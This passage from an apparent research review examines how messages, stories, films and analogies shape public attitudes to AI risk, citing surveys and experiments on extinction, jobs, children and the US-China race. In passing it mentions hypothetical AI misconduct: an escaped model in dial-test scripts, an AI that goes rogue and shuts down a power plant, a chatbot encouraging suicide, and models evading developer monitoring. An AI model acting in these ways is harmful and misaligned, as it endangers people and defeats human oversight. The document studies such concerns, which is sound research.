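| Satellite security | Experts' story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellite security several times as much as attitudes to science funding, so closeness alone was evidently not enough. The experts' stories, which are more like ordinary journalism, seem to have changed attitudes very little. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives an effect of about 0.13 for satellite security and slightly below zero for science funding.

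Familiarity may explain part of the difference between the topics. Most people have never thought about satellite security, and in the science-funding experiment the personal stories changed attitudes only among people who knew little about the topic. This fits Chong and Druckman's weighted-sum model, in which a new consideration counts for more when a person has few others. But the researchers also used two questions about attitudes in the first experiment and seven in the second, so better measurement could account for some of the larger effect.

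People who write a story do much of the persuading themselves, unlike newspaper readers, and an experiment on climate change suggests that this difference could matter. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read one of three texts about life in 2050. The control group read a factual report. The other two groups read an AI-written letter, either as if from an unnamed person in the future or as if from their own child, with the child's name and details. Every text described one future with strong climate policies and one without.

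The letters increased parents' empathy with people living in 2050 by about 0.6 points on average, but did not change their support for a package of climate policies. On a 7-point scale of support, the estimated effects were −0.01 for the letter from a stranger and −0.05 for the letter from the parent's own child, and the 95% intervals rule out a rise of more than about 0.2 points. The letters also had no detectable effect on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity, and the child's letter worked no better than the stranger's.

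An exploratory analysis suggests a possible reason. Parents who read the letters rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. The contrast between the two futures may have made success seem harder, which could have offset some of the benefit of greater empathy. AI scenarios that end in either disaster or triumph could have the same effect.

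The comparison is flawed because the researchers, as planned, analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures and excluded 768 others. That left 659 people in the control group, 515 who read the stranger's letter and 480 who read the child's. If the groups started out about equal in size, more people gave up on the letters than on the report. But those who persisted with a letter were presumably more interested in it than average, and even they did not become more supportive.

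The two studies differ in subject and in how much the participants had to do, so their results do not contradict each other. Extinction from AI has something in common with both subjects. It is unfamiliar to many people, like satellite security, but unlike satellite security it has already been the subject of many films.

### Science fiction as a reference point

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting films to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in an experiment with 1,000 Americans, which they described on the website Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked which science-fiction films participants had seen, putting this question before the ones about the weapons for half the participants and after them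 for the other half. Neither change had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. People who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first.

The result for film fans is tentative, because effects that appear only in one small group often fail to replicate. Being asked about *Terminator* is also a much weaker experience than watching it. But the finding agrees with that of Bingaman and colleagues, who found that pictures of film robots alone had no detectable effect on support for AI.

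Interviews help explain why familiar films don't simply frighten people. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's launch and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what they expected to happen. Fifty mentioned science fiction unprompted. The students easily imagined bad futures, drawing on *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and even those who had not seen the films knew their plots. Their good futures were mostly vague or about robots washing the dishes.

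Few of the students expected the bad futures to come true as shown. They typically thought the films exaggerated a real problem, or that such things might happen in 100 or 200 years. Some had become more positive about AI because they found the films excessively gloomy. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a serious concern about AI because it sounds like a film.

The August dial tests seem to show the opposite. After hearing about the escaped model, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and they took the danger more seriously than the July groups had. A real incident could give people a reason to expect what they had previously only imagined. Or the script may have weakened the usual objection by mentioning Hollywood first.

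Documentaries mix real events with the dramatic style of fiction, but there do not seem to be any published experiments on the recent ones about AI. At a screening described in Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), a panel of academics praised one of these films for its range of voices and criticised it for amplifying hype. The panel was judging the film's content, and the audience may have reacted quite differently.

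The students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed after ChatGPT's launch relied less on films than the earlier group did. They had used chatbots themselves and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some said using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were. Others wondered what would come next if a machine could already hold a fluent conversation.

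## Which harms move people to act?

When people have to choose between messages about AI, they tend to pick those about lost jobs and harm to children and to reject those about human extinction. It is less clear whether the messages they pick would get anyone to sign a petition or write to a politician. All the tests were surveys of the public, so they can't show which harms would lead a manager to change a firm's plans.

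### How the Seismic Foundation ranked the messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

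The simplest score for this kind of test is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

If a message about jobs appears 200 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 90 times and the least compelling 30 times, its score is (90 − 30) / 200 = 0.3. With those two counts reversed it would score −0.3, and with equal counts it would score zero. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all the messages average about zero, and some must be negative.

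Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored well, and those about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says it came last in all demographic groups, but the results section says it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

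Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance shouldn't have changed the ranking much. The bigger problem is that each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner could say about it. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was zero without it. A better or worse message about extinction could have changed that theme's average by a similar amount.

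The results also depend on which themes were tested, and none of the 18 messages was specifically about the environment, which came first in a later British study. The winning theme, jobs, looked less promising in focus groups. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) similarly found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs among 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy, yet AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies.

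Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to put pressure on governments over AI, and the paper argues for this from its first page. That aim could have influenced how the authors wrote the messages and interpreted the scores, but it doesn't bias the count of people's choices.

### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One is that people avoid thinking about death, so they dismiss messages that remind them of it. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster seems unrealistic to them. Few would guess that something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The third is that people engage more with information that relates to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child, but an AI takeover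 is unlike anything they have experienced.

The study tested none of these explanations. It recorded which messages people chose but not why, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

Their own ranking is some evidence against the idea that people avoid thoughts of death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in huge numbers, did better than messages about inequality. Familiarity may explain this, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that also suggests frightening people does not simply make them stop listening. Of three articles about the risk of extinction from AI, the most frightening raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest rating on a 7-point scale,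 compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found that article less credible, which reduced its effect.

A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely, so they may see little reason to contact a politician about it. If so, evidence could change the ranking. In September 2026, almost a year after the test, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic about the odds of human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll from the same month. Extinction might still come last, but a ranking from October 2025 can't establish that.

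### From choosing a message to signing a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned to give different people messages about different harms and then measure actions such as signing a petition, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur, describes the resulting trial of March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

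This is stronger evidence than the Seismic ranking, which came from a contest between slogans, because each score here came from people who had read about that harm. The two studies also agree about extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers rescaled the results. If so, the 86-point gap could represent a large or a modest difference in willingness. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't include the most important figure here, which is how signing varied with what people had read.

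The post also compares a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the Pennsylvania campaign had a single local project to defeat. The difference in participation may depend as much on how easy and winnable each campaign was as on which harm people care about.

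According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, but this is only a correlation. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that outrage predicted how widely real petitions spread but not how many signatures they received. In climate research, The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that a test of 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans suggested that positive messages work best for collective action. No published test of AI messages is nearly that large.

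As with the COVID-19 messages, people's stated preferences in another climate study were a poor guide to what worked. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* found that focus groups preferred polite requests to take part, but forceful appeals did better as Facebook adverts. The favourites in the Seismic test might also do worse in practice.

### Quotations without names

The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and asked whether they agreed with five quotations from public figures, without naming the speakers. The table shows the national results from *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026).

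| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment and respect for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | The US should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
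| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Because the names were removed, people couldn't simply side with a politician or pope they liked. However, the quotations differ in much more than their view of AI. The pope asks engineers to be good, which is hard to oppose, and names no particular harm. Hawley is far more combative. He defends working people, which is close to the jobs theme that came first in the Seismic test, but he also complains about a rich elite, which is closer to the inequality theme that did badly. None of the five quotations is about extinction, so the quotation test can't confirm that extinction messages do badly. It also measured agreement, which demands even less of people than choosing the message most likely to make them act.

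The same survey included a randomised experiment on voting. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters responded well to candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children. Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about changing their vote shouldn't be taken literally. Their institute also has a stake in the argument, because it has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

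### Does a sense of inevitability discourage action?

A message can focus on the right harm and still leave people thinking that nothing can be done. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, Kendall-Taylor (2026) argues that even supporters of regulation make this mistake. One example is Senator Chris Van Hollen's remark that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. According to Kendall-Taylor, such talk makes AI companies seem untouchable, whether the speaker expects a utopia or an apocalypse, and people who believe nobody can stop AI have no reason to demand laws. Kendall-Taylor suggests explaining that people make these products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that lawmakers can control this industry like any other.

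Kendall-Taylor runs the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to talk about social problems, and the argument draws on its research. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the institute used interviews, focus groups and survey experiments to test ways of explaining AI on 8,255 Americans (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that explaining how people choose the data, design the systems and interpret the results made participants less likely to believe that AI works without humans. In focus groups and interviews, people who learned that AI isn't conscious began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control.

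These findings support the claim that wording can change whether people see AI as under human control. They are much weaker evidence that people who feel more in control will demand regulation. Someone who believes that engineers have AI under control might see less need for a law. A direct test would give two groups the same warning, add a claim that AI is unstoppable for one of them, and then offer both a petition for regulation.

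Some participants had argued that AI might one day take over, and FrameWorks Institute reports that this fear eased when they heard that AI has no consciousness. But a system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue aims its developers did not intend. The institute counted the loss of "existential fears" as a success because it wanted to direct attention to bias and social justice, though a campaigner worried about catastrophe would see it as a failure.

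A message can give people a sense of control without playing down the danger. In British dial tests described in *UK Compass*, the strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. A warning about extinction can include all four, though many state only the danger.

### Is it wrong to look for the message that works?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks some of this research is propaganda. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng writes that people who sincerely fear extinction deserve respect, even though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by an unnamed "UK group" whose findings resemble Social Change Lab's, and predicts many arguments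 about warfare and the environment now that warnings of extinction have failed to persuade people. Ng compares this with fears about nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to more deaths from air pollution. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt had earlier accused AI safety groups of tailoring messages by age, gender and politics to make AI seem as dangerous as possible.

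The usual reply is that starting from what people already care about is ordinary political communication. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes this case and adds that AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on persuasion. Social Change Lab presents its research as a way to help more people take part in decisions about AI. A candidate who talks to tenants about rents and to shopkeepers about crime isn't lying to either group, as long as the candidate is sincere about both.

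A campaigner who believes that AI threatens jobs, says so accurately and asks for a law that would help workers does not deceive anyone by first testing which wording people prefer. The campaigner would be deceiving people if they doubted the claim about jobs or hid that the law was really meant to prevent extinction.

Some of the advice in the Seismic paper crosses this line. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that memorable cases, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still consider such stories useful for making AI a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners who told these stories without saying how common the deaths are would knowingly exploit a mistake their audience was likely to make. Ng's objection is a good one here, but it does not show that concern about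 children or jobs is mistaken. That depends on evidence about the harms themselves.

### From children's safety to catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones, so their strategy depends on concern about everyday harms leading to rules that cover both. They suggest that anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government could later use the same institutions against larger dangers. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental agenda, but they admit that campaigns could also produce only age limits on chatbots.

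*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to recent laws. In 2025, California passed rules on chatbots and, in the same session, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois followed with laws on advanced models. The post calls the link between the two kinds of rule unproven. Passing both in one session doesn't show that the chatbot rules helped SB 53, and legislators were already considering catastrophic risk the year before, when California's governor vetoed a stronger bill on advanced models.

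The rules also overlap only partly. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns little about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or would evade its developers' monitoring. A law on children's safety could create the auditor's job and the power to demand documents, but someone would still have to argue for tests of these other risks.

People who are unmoved by a slogan about extinction may still support rules against catastrophic failures. When Toscano and Stone asked voters about specific cases, 70% supported penalties for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support was 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Campaigners can also connect present problems to future catastrophes in a single message, as the script from Engagious does.

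A coalition built on everyday harms could split over what to ask for. One reader of the post replied that they would join a movement about the damage AI is visibly doing now, but not one focused only on extinction, because they think the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong. To find out how common this view is, researchers could persuade people to support a children's safety law, then tell half of them that its backers also want limits on the most powerful models. They could then compare how many people in each half withdraw their support.

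## What do comparisons with weapons, races, tools and people do?

Comparing AI to something familiar suggests to people how dangerous it is, where the danger comes from and what to do about it. Some people find the comparison with nuclear war exaggerated. Answers about the "race" with China depend heavily on whether pollsters ask people to give anything up. Most experiments on human-like wording have found little effect on trust or blame. None of this research covered managers separately.

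### How a comparison suggests a remedy

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments on attitudes to crime. People preferred rehabilitation to punishment when researchers presented crime as a virus infecting a city, but were less forgiving when it was presented as a beast preying on the city. Doctors treat an infection and look for its source, while hunters kill a beast. In Entman's terms, one word can supply both a cause and a remedy.

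Comparisons for AI can work the same way. The table shows what each one most obviously suggests.

| AI is like... | Source of the danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon | A few states or firms building something immensely destructive | Treaties, inspectors, control of materials |
| A pandemic | Something that spreads without anyone steering it | Early warning, containment, preparation |
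| A race | A rival who gets there first | More speed, fewer rules |
| A tool | A careless or malicious user | Training and penalties for users |
| A person | The system's own wishes or character | Teaching it better values, or restraining it |

Two people can therefore agree that AI is very dangerous and still want opposite policies.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023, researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It calls on the world to prioritise reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "alongside" other large dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no cause or remedy, so the two comparisons mainly convey the scale of the risk.

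Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then put it to a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers. Among the dissenters, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. About 9% thought people would stay in control, and another 9% mentioned AI's benefits. Only 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction. (Some people gave more than one reason.)

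Many of the objections were to the comparison itself. One person found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and others wrote that pandemics and wars were more serious or more realistic. As Rethink Priorities points out, someone could reject the comparison and still support action against AI risk. One person who disagreed with the statement still wrote that AI has damaging power and needs to be controlled "like nuclear weapons", but could improve daily life.

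The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, that it is in the same class of dangers, or only that it belongs on the list. People who read it the first way had more to disagree with.

An older survey helps explain why the comparison sounded wrong to some people. GovAI's *Appendix C*, part of a study published in 2019, reports how Americans rated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. On average, they rated the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, slightly below weapons of mass destruction (49%) and infectious diseases (50%). But they rated AI's impact at 2.29, compared with 3.04 for the weapons and 2.69 for the diseases. Only climate change had a lower impact score. The signatories were comparing AI to two dangers that Americans had considered worse, at least before ChatGPT was released.

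These results do not show that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war reduces agreement with the statement, because everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey saw it. People who thought AI less serious than nuclear war might have rejected the statement even without the comparison. A simple experiment could test this by removing the comparison for a random half of participants, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

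Some dissenters pictured AI as an ordinary machine. They wrote that it would only do what people programmed it to do, or asked why nobody could just switch it off. A more frightening comparison would probably not have persuaded them, because they disagreed about what kind of thing AI is.

### Which nuclear lesson?

Researchers have taken the nuclear analogy much further than the statement did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These researchers typically justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies have peaceful and military uses, could give a state a large strategic advantage, and could do harm on a global scale.

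They also describe large differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI. Computer chips are harder for inspectors to detect than radioactive material. Other people can copy a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once they are released, and nuclear technology has no close equivalent. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about the risks from AI.

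People who accept the analogy with nuclear weapons can draw almost opposite lessons from it. Some want an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and others want a Manhattan Project to build powerful AI first. Other proposals include treaties to limit the spread of advanced AI and controls on chips modelled on those for uranium. One group of researchers, adapting the cold-war idea of mutual assured destruction, suggests that rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A less dramatic proposal, modelled on the rules for nuclear power stations, would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold. A newspaper reader who learns only that AI is "like nuclear weapons" cannot tell which of these policies the writer has in mind.

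Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One lesson for AI is that rivals will not think an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. A second lesson comes from the Soviet spies who stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. If rivals can steal the main ideas and stay close behind, a laboratory should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give it extra time at the end.

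This is a good defence of the analogy as a research method, but it is less convincing for headlines, which have no room for the differences that the researchers spend many pages on. The review may also make the analogy look more useful than it is, because Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, which probably excluded some that simply reject the comparison.

In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

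The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is an effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is no effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely with an effect as without one. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The evidence on whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

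The reading may not have caused the apparent fall in confidence in safety testing, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after it, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to attract more sceptical answers, confidence would have appeared to fall anyway. The nuclear comparison was also only a small part of the text, so the experiment cannot show whether it made any difference.

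### A race with two opposite remedies

According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. But politicians and companies often describe it as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of people using the race framing to argue against regulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the ban never became law. Its supporters said the US would lose to China without the ban.

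Abiri rejects three assumptions behind this argument: that a lead gained by dropping rules would last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed is worth more to national security than the lost safety. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This counts against a lasting lead, though it doesn't show what would have happened under stricter rules.

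The idea of a race can support opposite policies. If the danger is that China wins, the US should speed up, but if the danger is that racing leads both countries to neglect safety, both should slow down.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments of both kinds in an experiment with 2,000 Americans, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* and published in 2019. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

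- A senior national security official said that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk was the source for an article saying that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking was the source for an article with the same warning, which also called for using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that might worsen the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the US had to give up some of its advantages.

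Only the article quoting Musk had a detectable effect. It reduced agreement with military investment but did not detectably increase support for cooperation. The official's call to stay ahead changed neither answer.

GovAI says that agreement with military investment fell "by 27%", without giving the unit. This could mean 27 percentage points, a 27% fall relative to the control group, or 0.27 points on the answer scale. The last seems most likely to me, because 27 percentage points would be a very large effect for a short article and the researchers say their messages did little to change people's preferences. The appendix gives no figures that would settle it, so only the direction of the result is usable.

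Even the direction needs some caution. Musk's and Hawking's articles both warned of catastrophic war, yet only one had an effect. The speaker or the appeal to common humanity may have made the difference, or it may have been chance. With three articles and two policies there were six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be:

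$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of talking about a race, since even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning. No later experiment appears to isolate it either. Researchers could do this by giving two groups the same facts about American and Chinese AI, describing the situation as a race to only one group, and then asking both about safety rules.

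### What do people give up when they choose to win?

Without such an experiment, the best recent evidence comes from polls, which seem to disagree. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports strong public support for winning the AI race. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), from the polling firm Change Research, reports that most voters would choose stricter rules. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more moderate enthusiasm for leading.

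| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Swartz, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if US companies become less competitive? | Majority for stricter rules |
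| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | Majority for stricter rules |

The surveys disagree mostly because they asked different questions. RAND and Pew asked about leadership without mentioning any trade-off, which makes it easy to support. Change Research asked what voters would give up for it. Most voters in its March 2025 survey supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, but most chose rules when they had to choose between rules and leadership.

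Zhang and Dafoe had found something similar when they asked about their two policies separately. Support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people evidently did not see the policies as alternatives, even though each question mentioned a drawback of the policy.

A forced choice is not neutral either, because it requires people to accept that stricter rules would slow the US down. Someone who agrees with Abiri that good rules can help companies has no way to say so. The April question also presented the stricter rules as definite but said the US would only "potentially" lose its lead. People might answer differently if slightly better testing meant a certain Chinese lead. Swartz's published text doesn't give exact percentages for the choice, so it is unclear how close the result was.

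Few Americans think the US is ahead in AI, which is another difficulty for warnings that regulation would end its lead. In the Pew survey, 12% said that the US was more advanced and 36% said that China was, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. People who think China is already ahead may believe that the US has no lead to lose.

The survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between AI regulations without describing a contest with China. On average, people put safety before innovation and preferred international rules to national ones, for every use of AI that the researchers tested. People do not seem to see AI regulation mainly as a handicap for their country unless someone presents it that way, though the experiment did not test the effect of presenting it that way.

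### A tool, a brain or a thief

Members of the public also make their own comparisons. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 Americans each month to complete the phrase "AI is like...". They discarded unusable answers, including some that resembled ChatGPT's, and kept about 11,800. They used software and their own judgement to sort most of these into 20 groups.

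The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). About 1% compared AI to a god, and 0.5% (57 people) to a thief of other people's writing, art or jobs.

The researchers also scored how human-like each metaphor was. A language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it":

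$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

A metaphor counted as human-like if it scored above zero. "AI is a teacher" does, because "he is a teacher" is a much more natural sentence than "it is a teacher". Other software rated how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound.

Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. Chatbots were spreading and changing quickly in those months, so people may have been describing new experiences with them as much as repeating comparisons they had read.

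People who described AI with warmer metaphors trusted it more. Demographic traits, the date of the survey and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The human-likeness of a metaphor mattered less than its warmth and competence. For example, people who compared AI to a library also tended to trust it, although a library is not human-like.

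The link between warm metaphors and trust is partly circular. Someone who writes that AI is like a wise old friend who gives very helpful advice has almost said that they trust it. People also answered the metaphor question first, which may have influenced their answers about trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether metaphors change behaviour, but they recommend describing AI as a tool and not as a genie or a god, to discourage people from relying on it too much. That advice assumes that changing the description would change people's trust, which only an experiment could show.

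### Does human-like wording change trust?

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this assumption on 954 people. They invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two personal assistants or two drone systems, and wrote two descriptions of each product. One of the two used human-like language, such as saying that the system knows, decides or tells the user something, or mentioning its neurons. Participants saw one product from each pair described in human-like terms and the other in plainer ones. They then answered one or both of these questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give better results for its users.

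When asked about personal trust, participants chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51.0% (95% interval about 49.6% to 52.4%). The interval could be somewhat different after accounting for each person making several choices. Any overall preference for human-like descriptions is therefore probably small.

The average doesn't show some differences between products. In the first of two studies, people preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, and plainer descriptions of drones. In the second, the researchers changed the kind of human-like language used for each product, and only the preference for human-like descriptions of personal assistants remained significant. Participants' comments were mostly about what the products did. One said they would trust AI to transport goods more than people. When people have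 a concrete use to think about, a verb such as "decides" may not matter much.

The German experiment described earlier even found that machine-like wording raised trust. Together, these results give little support to the common worry that human-like descriptions generally make people trust AI too much. They don't cover chatbots that are themselves designed to seem human. Someone who talks every evening to a chatbot with a name and a friendly voice gets much more exposure to human-like cues than someone who reads an 80-word product description.

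### Does it change whom people blame?

Hou and colleagues ran a broader test in early 2026. Besides the 97 people who read about catastrophes, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets used human-like language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

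Before and after reading, participants ranked who was responsible when AI caused harm: the user, the developer or company deploying the system, or the AI itself. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants also answered questions about losing control of AI, replacing doctors and teachers with AI, safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society.

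When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three measures of responsibility. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. These 12 results are more informative than ordinary non-significant results, because a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

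But for language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive on whether human-like language changes how much readers blame the AI system or the user, or how much they fear losing control. Critics of such language care about these outcomes, and journalists describe language models as thinking more often than any other AI system. The study therefore does not rule out a modest effect where it would matter most. It also tested only one reading session, and participants had probably met phrases like "the AI thinks" many times before, so removing them from eight pages would not undo that earlier exposure.

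Petersen and Almor, by contrast, found that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the AI and its creators, as reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). The two results may be compatible. In the study by Hou and colleagues, people read general articles and then judged separate incidents. A description might matter more when it is part of the report of the accident. For example, "The chatbot lied to a customer" and "the airline's chatbot software produced a false answer" suggest different culprits, and only the second mentions the airline.

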